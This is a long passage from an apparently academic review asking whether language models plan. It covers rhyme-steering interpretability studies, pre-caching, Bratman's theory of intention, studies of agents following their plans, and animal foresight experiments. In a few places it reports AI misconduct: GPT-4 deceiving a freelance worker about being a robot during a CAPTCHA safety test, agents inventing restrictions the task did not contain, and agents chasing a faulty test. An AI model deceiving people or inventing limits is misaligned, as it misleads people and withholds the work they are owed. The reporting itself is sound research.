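Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. In that model, five attention heads, which are components that move information between positions, carried most of the rhyme information from the first line's last word to the newline. The other models continued to rely on the first line's last word directly.

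The middle column is weak evidence of planning. An improvising model also has to look back at "fright" when it reaches the end of its own line. If researchers have replaced "fright" with "fear" internally, it will rhyme with "fear" instead. So a successful change at the last word shows where the model keeps the sound it has to match, but not when it chooses the ending.

The 67% for Gemma-3-27B has a similar weakness, although Ma and Rui call the newline in this model a planning site. The model might copy the rhyme sound to the newline and use it only at the end of the next line. Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme switched, not whether the words before it changed to fit the new one, so they tested something like the forward condition but not the backward one. Maar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They found that steering at the newline works well in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B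 and affects the words leading up to the rhyme about as much as steering at the last word does.

Jacopin's results for small models agree with Ma and Rui's. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at the newline made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Replacing all activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme redirected 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), reported replicating the Haiku result, but a July 2026 correction narrowed this claim. The intervention had worked only at the last token before the rhyming word, where it could succeed even if the model was improvising.

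Jacopin has good reason to call the newer result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because the two studies looked for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a particular completed line, while Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words, which could miss a plan stored in some other form. But replacing everything at the newline also had almost no effect, and that test doesn't depend on finding the right features.

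Different definitions of planning explain some of the remaining disagreement. On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found that features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. They also found features for sounds such as "et", and others for compulsion that responded to phrases like "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues were looking for a plan to write a particular word, but under the broader definition in *What's the plan?*, the sound features could count as part of a plan if they also influenced the words before the rhyme.

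### Whether the line leads to its rhyme

The sharpest disagreement is between *What's the plan?* and Hanna and Ameisen, because both studies tested Qwen-3 models and asked whether a model prepares for the end of a line while writing the middle.

Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming, which meets the forward condition. The intervention also changed the middle of the second line. To test whether this change helped the model reach the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and altered lines, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the altered words did not clearly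 help.

Maar and colleagues used a simpler steering method. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from one rhyme family, did the same for another family, and added 1.5 times the difference between the averages at a single position in a new poem. To test the words leading up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. One steered line was "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". If the model often completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with an "-ight" word when there is no first line to rhyme with, the earlier words in the line must make that ending likely. When completing lines that had been written to rhyme, all 23 models supplied words from the right family more often than chance.

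Each test has a weakness. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, so a model that can find a rhyme at the last moment will sometimes succeed whatever the earlier words are. This could hide a modest benefit from those words. The test in *What's the plan?* could make planning look more common than it is. A first line that ends in "night" will often be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may well end in "light" without any plan. Steering doesn't fully solve this, because an average over many "-ight" lines may capture their usual subjects as well as their sound.

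The two results may also describe the same behaviour at different distances. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that carry rhyme information and mainly affect words towards the end of the line. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted a word such as "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night". A model that prepares for its rhyme only in the last few words could pass the test in *What's the plan?* and still seldom plan far ahead.

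Differences between the models matter too. In several of these studies, larger models showed stronger signs of planning, and none of the open models is known to work exactly like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict existing text is always given the correct next word, so wrongly predicting "a" never affects the text that follows. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more. Developers train current reasoning models this way, but none of these studies examined the internals of a frontier model from 2026.

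### Preparing information for later

A model can also prepare for later words without fitting the words in between to them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might contain information useful for later words. With pre-caching, the model computes something now that only later predictions need. With breadcrumbs, it computes what it needs for the next word, and the result also happens to be useful later.

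To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained a "myopic" model in which each position learned only to predict its own next word. In ordinary training, an error on a later word also adjusts the computations at earlier words, and they blocked that adjustment. If the myopic model did much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must have relied on pre-caching.

They first built a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. The model receives a random number *x* at each position and must sometimes output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute each one as its number arrives, even though the result is only useful later. The ordinary models learned to do this, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero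 would have given an error of 1.26.

The difference was small on ordinary text. The table shows the prediction error of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, after each kind of training.

| Training | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier words | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words, so breadcrumbs explain most of what this model does. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Wu and colleagues tested.

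Pre-caching and planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense can each occur without the other. A model could store a sine for later without changing anything it writes in the meantime, which would fail the backward condition. Conversely, a representation of "accountant" helps the model predict the next word, "an", so even myopic training could in principle produce it. A small myopia gap is therefore weak evidence against this kind of planning.

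Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead the prepared information reaches. They compressed a model's activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between a code *A* for everything before the answer and a code *B* for a later step:

I(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

This is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other, and it grows as they become more closely related.

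In small models trained on an artificial grammar, the measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, but it stayed high in models trained to find routes through a network of numbered points. On short routes, the activations before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal.

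Each network had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no points with them. When a model gave one correct route, its earlier activations also contained information about the other. On short routes, they contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

These are correlations, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) explains why such signals are hard to interpret. It might be possible to decode an unused route from activations because they encode how the points are related, because the model computed where each route leads, or because the decoding method learned to reconstruct the route. A model could also represent the existence of a second route without evaluating it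 as an option.

### Grammar, speech and longer plans

This criterion captures the fact that planners do things now for the sake of something later, which the other criteria mostly miss. It also distinguishes between two ways of solving a Blocksworld problem. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the only goal is to have B on C. Someone who fits the first step to the goal can pick up B immediately, while someone who follows the standard recipe unstacks C first, as they would for any other goal. By this criterion, only the rebuilding half of the recipe is fitted to a later outcome.

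The main worry is that the criterion counts cases that involve too little planning to be interesting. Hanna and Ameisen relate the choice between "a" and "an" to research on grammatical agreement. Almost every fluent speaker makes this choice correctly without any sense of having made a plan. If it counts as planning, then planning is so common that knowing a model can plan gives us almost no evidence about whether it could organise a wedding.

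One reply is that researchers describe human speech in the same way. Wu and colleagues cite decades of linguistic research indicating that people anticipate words, and sometimes whole sentences, while speaking. Psychologists call this utterance planning. Maar and colleagues add that people do this even though their general planning abilities are limited. It would be unfair to use the word "planning" for a person who selects "accountant" before saying "an" and refuse it to a model that does the same.

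The reply justifies using the word "planning", but it gives up the larger claim about a general ability to plan. People don't infer from a child's correct use of "an" that the child can solve a planning problem like the Sussman anomaly. The evidence for people also differs, since researchers can't suppress "rabbit" in a poet's mind and see how the line changes, as they can in a language model.

Rhyming is a better test of planning than agreement because several words come before the goal. But those words depend on one another much less than the actions in a Blocksworld plan do. A poor choice in the middle of the line makes the ending clumsier but rarely impossible. *What's the plan?* acknowledges that limited planning abilities are enough to shape the next line's rhyme.

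A harder test would apply the same interventions to a problem in which later actions depend on earlier ones. Researchers could change a model's internal representation of the goal while it solves a Blocksworld problem and check whether its first moves change to suit the new goal. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers came close to this by changing the network's activations to redirect a box, but the network was trained only on that game. For language models, the clearest causal evidence so far covers only a line of verse, a few tokens of code, or the word before a noun.

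## The view that planning is committing to a course of action

Someone who buys eggs on Thursday for a cake on Saturday has fitted an earlier step to a later goal, and has also made up their mind to bake. They will probably turn down an invitation that clashes with the baking, and they don't reconsider the decision every morning. By the last of the six criteria, this commitment is what makes it planning, even if the recipe turns out to be bad.

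### Bratman's theory of intention

The criterion comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. Some philosophers had analysed an intention as a combination of desire and belief, so that a person who intends to hail a cab wants one and believes that raising an arm will get it. On Bratman's theory, an intention about the future has several effects on the person who forms it.

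- It settles what they will do. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday stops weighing Sunday against Monday, and normally sets off when the time comes.
- It resists reconsideration. The decision isn't final, but they need some reason to reopen it.
- It has to fit their beliefs and their other intentions. They can't sensibly intend to fly on Sunday while believing that the airport will be closed.
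- It calls for further reasoning about means. Before Sunday, they have to work out how to get to the airport.

*Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he regards such requirements as demands of rationality, so someone who disregards them is reasoning badly about what to do.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman uses a flight to show how a partial plan works. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to reach the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he rules it out because he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, so he only has to weigh the speed and convenience of the cab against the lower cost of the bus.

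Bratman gives two reasons why people don't wait to decide everything until the time comes. Thinking takes time, and people may have little of it when they have to act. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. For example, his spouse can arrange to meet his plane only if he has settled on a flight. But settling every detail early would waste effort, because circumstances may change before the details matter.

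A plan serves neither purpose if its owner constantly reconsiders it. Suppose you are on your way to a play and learn that a string quartet is performing nearby. If you stopped to compare the two, you might rightly prefer the quartet. But comparing them takes time and effort, especially if you have arranged dinner and a lift home around the play. When that burden outweighs the benefit of switching, it can be reasonable to carry on with a choice you would have abandoned on reflection. Bratman adds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider and instead rely on habits, which are reasonable if they work well enough over the long run.

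### Having a recipe and having an intention

The word "plan" can mean a sequence of actions or a person's state of mind. The computer scientist Martha Pollack built a definition on this distinction, which Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, summarise from her 1990 chapter as treating a plan as a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, list four attitudes that a person needs in order to have a plan to do something:

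1. They believe that performing certain actions would amount to doing it. These actions are the recipe.
2. They believe that they can perform each of the actions.
3. They intend to perform each of them.
4. They intend to do the thing by performing them.

A person with only the first two attitudes knows a recipe, and the last two turn it into a plan. None of the four requires the recipe to work. *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) gives the example of someone who plans to find out how Kathy is feeling by ringing the hospital, asking for her room and saying "How are you doing?" Kathy has already gone home, so the plan will fail, but it is still their plan. Pollack needed this distinction for a program that answered questions about computer mail, because a helpful answer to a confused user depends on what the user is mistakenly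 trying to do.

The criterion therefore sorts cases very differently from the one that counts valid plans.

| Case | Is there a valid plan? | Does it count as planning by commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward prints a perfect Blocksworld plan and stops | Yes | No, because it adopts no aim |
| Someone means to ring Kathy at the hospital | No | Yes |
| Someone reads a cake recipe out of curiosity | Yes | No |
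| Someone decides to clear the garage on Saturday, without knowing how | Not yet | Yes, if they go on to work out how |
| A robot makes a new plan before every action and never keeps to one | Often | No |

The first row looks odd because people usually call Fast Downward a planning program. Such programs are still relevant to the theory because they work out recipes, which a planning agent also has to do whenever it needs a way to carry out something it has already decided on.

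The last row describes the robot that flipped a light switch forever. If it had adopted its first plan and kept to it, it would have opened the door after one needless flip.

### An agent that filters its options

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. They objected that planning programs of the time assumed the world would stand still while the program was thinking. Decision theory, which tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected value, ignored the time needed to work that out. Their design has stores for beliefs, desires, known recipes and adopted plans, and it works roughly as follows:

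1. A means-end reasoner takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes other options when the surroundings change.
3. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with the adopted plans.
4. An override mechanism watches for certain problems and opportunities. If an option that the filter has removed triggers it, the agent reconsiders the intention that stands in the way.
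5. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options and adds its choice to the adopted plans.

For example, an agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, as long as it has not decided how to pay for the book. Once it intends to pay in cash, the two plans conflict.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. Bratman and colleagues accept that a fast filter will sometimes let through options that conflict with existing plans and sometimes block options that don't. The potential saving is large. If existing plans rule out half the options at each of ten steps, the number of possible sequences falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

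The hard part is deciding how easily the override should trigger. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that plans to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube with her.

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes, and she turns it up | Worth it, because this is far cheaper |
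| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes, and she repairs it | Not worth it, because thinking it over cost more than she gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and she replaces it anyway | Not worth it, because nothing changed |
| There is a different spare tube, which is worse than hers | No | She was right to carry on |
| The spare is slightly better, and a comparison would have been quick | No | She missed a small gain |
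| The spare is slightly better, but a comparison would have delayed important work | No | She was right to carry on |

No override mechanism can make an agent reconsider its plan in exactly the cases where it should. An agent that reconsidered only when a change was worthwhile would have to know this before deliberating, so its designer could have it change plans without deliberating. Making an agent less likely to waste time on reconsidering also makes it more likely to miss a worthwhile change. In related work, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formally specifies the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal.

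### Arguments about intentions in language models

Much like Fast Downward, a language model that prints a Blocksworld plan in reply to a question has only produced a recipe, and whether it has adopted the goal makes no further difference. The question is more interesting when a model continues to act, or when its words appear to express an intention.

Sceptics deny that models intend anything by what they write. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) describes the best-known version of this view, in which Emily Bender and colleagues call the models "stochastic parrots" and argue that a system trained only to predict sequences has no access to the intentions of the people who wrote its training text. The paper replies that models, unlike parrots, have rich internal states that cause what they write, and that they probably plan implicitly. The rhyming experiments have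 since provided evidence of such planning in some models. But choosing "rabbit" before writing a line is a very brief commitment, and the experiments don't show whether the model would resist reconsidering it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people sometimes attribute to them. Much of its argument concerns "intentionality" in the philosophers' sense of being about something. It argues that even if a model's word "Paris" refers to the city because the model uses a reliable link between its internal states and the world, this wouldn't show that the model uses the link intentionally. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a model can commit to a course of action, since something can refer without planning, as a street sign does.

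Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a middle position. To predict how a text continues, a model can infer what its author probably believes and wants. What it infers then shapes the continuation as a writer's own intentions would. If a story says that a woman has resolved to leave town, the model may go on to have her pack a bag and buy a ticket. The intention here seems to belong to the character. It is harder to attribute it only to her when software connects the model's text to a payment system, so that writing about the purchase buys a real ticket. Andreas concludes that language models can serve as building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

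*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds "a limited sense" in which models have something like communicative intentions. Its example is a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write down its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then deceived the worker. People set the overall goal, but the model supplied the subgoal of deceiving the worker.

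In Bratman's terms, the example shows an intention controlling the next action, which is only one of the effects he describes. For a stronger case, the model would have to keep up the deception over a long conversation, avoid remarks that would expose it, and prepare answers to likely questions. Because Bratman defines intentions largely by what they do, researchers can look for these effects without first deciding whether a model is conscious.

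A sceptic can still object that Bratman's theory assumes an agent with desires. Bratman holds that the force of an intention ultimately depends on how well the whole practice of planning satisfies rational desires, and it is doubtful that a language model has any. But the 1988 design stores desires as data supplied by a designer. If that is enough, a goal in a prompt could play the same part. Otherwise, the 1988 design is not a planning agent either, which its inventors would presumably not accept.

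### Whether internal plans hold as a model writes

Some evidence suggests that a model's early internal plans are not very stable. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, starting from different numbers. The researchers then tested how well the model's activations at one point predicted the numbers it wrote later.

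The activations predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones, and their predictions improved as the lists grew. Near the start of a list, activations eight tokens before a number predicted it poorly, but later they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues explain that a human-written prompt is slightly foreign to a model, so its first plan relies on general expectations. As the model adds its own text, the plan shifts and then settles.

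The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The models always output their most probable next token, which can produce repetitive lists, and a repetitive list is easy to predict whether or not the model planned it. The same problem arises with a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

Their second experiment supports the theory less than their account of it suggests. The models were given 64 random numbers drawn around a known average and had to continue the series, first from the real numbers and then from their own. According to the theory, a model should start closer to the true average when it continues its own text. The 7-billion-parameter model's first numbers did not differ significantly between the two conditions for any of the seven averages tested. The larger model's differed significantly for five, but when it continued its own text, they were closer to the true average for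 only three of those and further from it for two.

If the explanation is right, a model becomes committed partly by writing, because it can't take back a word and each new word has to continue from the words before it. Its course of action would then be somewhat stable because of what it had already written, rather than because of a decision, as in Rosie's case.

### Whether agents keep to the plans they write

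An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the stated order, with extra actions allowed in between.

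On household tasks, web tasks and software repairs, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On a second set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more.

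These figures probably overstate how often the agents abandon their plans. Bratman allows a planner to drop a step that turns out to be unnecessary, but the check counts that as a failure. It is also hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly with each other (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and about as weakly with the program.

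Oota and colleagues also built software that made the agents act on their plans in particular ways. The table shows how often each model completed the household tasks.

| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44% | 54% | 11% |
| Wrote a plan, then acted freely | 48% | 54% | 15% |
| Had to follow the plan unchanged | 56% | 55% | 52% |
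| Revised the rest of the plan after each step when necessary | 63% | 66% | 55% |
| Split the task into subgoals and delegated them | 84% | 71% | 60% |

Writing a plan made little difference by itself. The agents did better when software enforced the plan, and better still when they could revise it, much as Bratman would expect when the unexpected can happen. On software repairs, however, two of the three models did better with a fixed plan than with step-by-step revision. The enforcing software also changed how the agents divided up their work, so not all of the improvement came from commitment.

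*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents fixed software bugs. The prompt gave the agent a plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the result. One model, GPT-5 mini, often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks like sensible flexibility. When the prompt put the fix before the reproduction test, another model, Devstral-small, tended to write the test first anyway. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, so some of the lapses were probably closer to forgetting than to a change of mind.

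Each model also fixed some bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, an agent following the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the code, without success, to make the test pass. Like Rosie when she ignores a better tube, these agents didn't reconsider when they needed to. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and those in the previous study are far less capable than today's best, so current leading agents may keep to their plans better.

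### Whether a written list can do the work of an intention

Many agents keep a to-do list that they update as they go. Bratman's theory allows an intention to be a piece of text. In the 1988 design, an adopted plan is an entry in a data store, and it counts as an intention because of how the rest of the system uses it. A separate process in that design checks every new option against the adopted plans. In a typical language-model agent, the list is part of the prompt, and the model that proposes the next action also has to detect any conflict between that action and the list.

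A list can still guide behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a plan they could edit, which the software showed them again at every turn. The list raised the success rate of weaker models by keeping them going long enough to attempt a fix. With stronger models, it hardly changed the success rate but lowered the cost, mainly because the agents stopped rechecking finished work. Bratman's theory predicts this saving, since a person who treats a question as settled doesn't have to go over it again.

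Other studies find that agents use lists badly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested agents on projects such as buying equipment, where a user may cancel some steps and ask for others again. Each agent had to keep its own record, do each permitted step exactly once and refuse the rest. The two agents built on open models failed even on the smallest projects when they had only a text record. Reasoning at every turn solved the problem only for a frontier agent.

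Software that enforces the record would only partly help. As *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* notes, a monitor of this kind can block an action but can't make the agent take one. It could serve as Bratman's filter, but something else would have to get the agent to act when the time came.

Agents often fail to follow through. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in simulated worlds that lasted 60 days. Common problems included not following up or retrying, and inventing restrictions that the task didn't contain. In over a third of the failures for which the researchers had kept the inputs, the agent had the necessary facts in front of it at its last decision. Reminders sometimes got the agent to resume an action, but it didn't always finish the remaining work in time.

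Standing instructions show a similar weakness. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found average compliance of 59.8% across 2,053 instructions developers had written for coding agents, with many instructions followed every time and many others never. The instructions were not the agents' own plans, but the result shows that an agent can have a text available and still not act on it.

People depend on written lists too. Someone who writes "ring the dentist on Tuesday" in a diary still intends to ring, even though they may not think about it again until Tuesday. The entry works because they habitually open the diary, follow it and keep Tuesday morning free. By the same standard, if an agent returns to its list, finishes what is on it and changes it only for a reason, the list serves most of the functions of an intention. If the agent needs a reminder to start and then misses the deadline,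 it has little more than a recipe for the task.

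## Whether behaviour alone can show planning: the animal experiments

Animals don't write plans or reasoning traces, so researchers have mostly had to use behaviour to judge whether animals plan. Since 2006, psychologists have argued over experiments in which apes, jays and ravens prepared for later events. Some think these animals anticipate the future. Others think they have learned to associate certain objects or actions with rewards, and repeat those choices without representing what comes next.

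### What a test has to exclude

Birds migrate before winter, but Yong (2008) explains in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that they are probably reacting to present signs that the season is changing. Researchers adopted three requirements to exclude such cases.

- The act should be new. A behaviour typical of the species may be inherited, however well it serves the future.
- It should serve a future need that differs from the present one. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which Zentall (2025) discusses in *Episodic memory in animals?*, only humans can act for a need they don't currently feel. A hungry animal that looks for food may be driven by hunger alone.
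- The act should not already have earned the animal a reward in that setting. Otherwise it may just be repeating what worked. Researchers therefore pay special attention to first trials.

Many experiments follow the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving based on a children's story. In the story, a girl dreams of a party where guests must bring their own spoons, and she can't eat the pudding because she doesn't have one. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed.

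### Apes that saved tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call ran an early version of the test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get grapes from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent the ape out of the room. An ape could get the grapes an hour later only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

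The apes selected, carried and saved suitable tools more often than a baseline predicted. Later experiments extended the delay to 14 hours and showed that the apes didn't need to see the apparatus while choosing.

Mulcahy and Call also tested four apes with no task waiting for them, to see whether apes carry tools out of habit. Two never brought the tool back and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. This is evidence against a general habit of carrying tools, but weaker evidence against learning from rewards, because an ape that never brings a tool can't learn that bringing one leads to a reward. The main experiments also did not meet the second requirement, since the apes presumably wanted grapes when they chose the tool.

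### Jays that stored breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues designed their 2007 study of western scrub-jays to meet all three requirements. They kept eight birds in cages with a room at each end. After a night without food, each bird spent two hours in one of the end rooms. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store.

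After three mornings in each room, the birds unexpectedly received whole pine nuts in the evening and could store them in either room. They stored an average of about 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review. In a second experiment, one room always had peanuts for breakfast and the other had dog kibble. The birds tended to store more of each food in the room that usually lacked it.

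In other experiments, jays stored and recovered food several times, so a bird that found its food gone, or found it just when it was hungry, could learn to store differently next time. Raby's birds could not learn this way because they stored food on only one evening. But *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes another explanation, suggested by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have seen less of it, which would spread their supplies and protect them from thieves. A bird with this tendency would behave just like a planner in both experiments.

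Amodio and colleagues devised a schedule that separates the two explanations. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation, and food was present every other day. Half the birds in the second of their two experiments had this schedule:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| Food | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

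On day 9, the birds could store food in all three rooms. A bird planning for the next morning should favour A, where it can expect to find no food. A bird that evens out its supplies should favour B, which had food only once, while A and C had it twice.

The six birds tested did neither consistently. In a statistical comparison, an even spread across the rooms had a probability of 72%, evening out supplies had 16%, and planning had 0.2%. This doesn't refute Raby's result, because the species was different, the schedule was harder to learn, and each visit lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that Raby's result also failed to replicate in Canada jays.

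Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, offer an explanation that needs neither foresight nor a special tendency to even out supplies. Their simulated birds have a number for each combination of food and storage site, which sets how readily they store that food there. Two rules change it:

1. When a bird returns to a site, it remembers what it stored there. Finding the food fresh raises the number, and finding it rotten or missing lowers it.
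2. The number slowly rises for any food the bird is hungry for while the site is available.

The second rule can explain the behaviour of Raby's birds, which never recovered any food. Under this rule, a bird that spends its mornings hungry in one room becomes more likely to store food there. If it has eaten peanuts but still wants kibble, it becomes more likely to store kibble.

Brea and colleagues tested the model on 28 published experiments, 11 of them about planning. With as many simulated birds as the original studies had real ones, it reproduced the significance of the main statistical results about half the time. With ten times as many, it did so 85% to 90% of the time. A rival model that replayed past events to predict the outcome of storing food did no better overall. However, they had to fit their model separately to each experiment because a single set of parameter values couldn't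 capture the differences between experiments. They therefore showed that simple learning could produce the results, but didn't establish that the real birds learned this way.

### Ravens that chose tools and tokens

Jays store food naturally, so *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) used tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. Five hand-raised ravens learned to open a box with a particular stone, to swap a token for food, or both. In the main experiments, a raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and several useless ones, then had to wait before it could use its choice. In two experiments, the tray also held food that the raven could take immediately, but the later reward was better.

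The table shows how often the ravens picked the useful object.

| Delay before use | Food on the tray? | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Very short | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens didn't always use what they picked. In the first experiment, they exchanged 77.6% of the tokens they chose. But they picked the useful object on all eight first trials and used it on six of them. Kabadayi and Osvath took this as evidence against habit, since a bird on its first trial had not yet seen what its choice would lead to after a delay.

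Jonathan Redshaw, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, told Scientific American at the time that flexible planning may have evolved at least twice. Later in 2017, Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published a more sceptical assessment. The ravens had already used the stone five times to get food, and the token 35 times, while the other objects had never got them anything. They might have picked the useful object because it had become valuable to them, regardless of what they expected to happen next. The first trials don't rule this out, because they were only the first trials with a delay, and the ravens had already been rewarded for using the object.

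Osvath and Tomas Persson had raised a similar possibility about apes in their 2013 study, *Great apes can defer exchange*. They acknowledged that the apes might have picked a token because training had rewarded it heavily, then exchanged it later as a separate learned act.

### How learned value can imitate planning

Johan Lind turned the objection into a working model in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). The model treats behaviour as a chain in which an animal encounters a situation *S*, does *B*, and then encounters a new situation *S*′. After each link, it updates two numbers:

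Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *v* is the strength of the tendency to do *B* in situation *S*, *u* is the built-in value of a situation, which is high for food, and *w* is the value a situation has acquired through learning. The learning rate α sets how far *v* and *w* move towards their new targets. Because the second equation passes value back to earlier situations, anything that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

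Suppose food is worth 10, α is 0.5, and everything else starts at zero. In training, a raven sees the stone, picks it up, drops it into the box and gets food. The numbers then change like this:

| Training trial | Learned value of holding the stone | Tendency to pick it up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

On the first trial, only holding the stone gains value, because it comes just before the food. From the second trial on, picking up the stone leads to holding it, which already has value, so the tendency to pick it up grows too.

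The raven now sees the stone on a tray with three useless objects. In the model, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*v*), where *v* is the option's strength and β sets how strongly the raven favours the best option. With β = 0.5, it picks the stone 95% of the time on the first trial. If the tray also holds food with a strength of 5, it still picks the stone 79% of the time. Nothing in the calculation represents the box while the raven is choosing, but when the box appears later, the raven has the stone and a strong tendency to drop it in.

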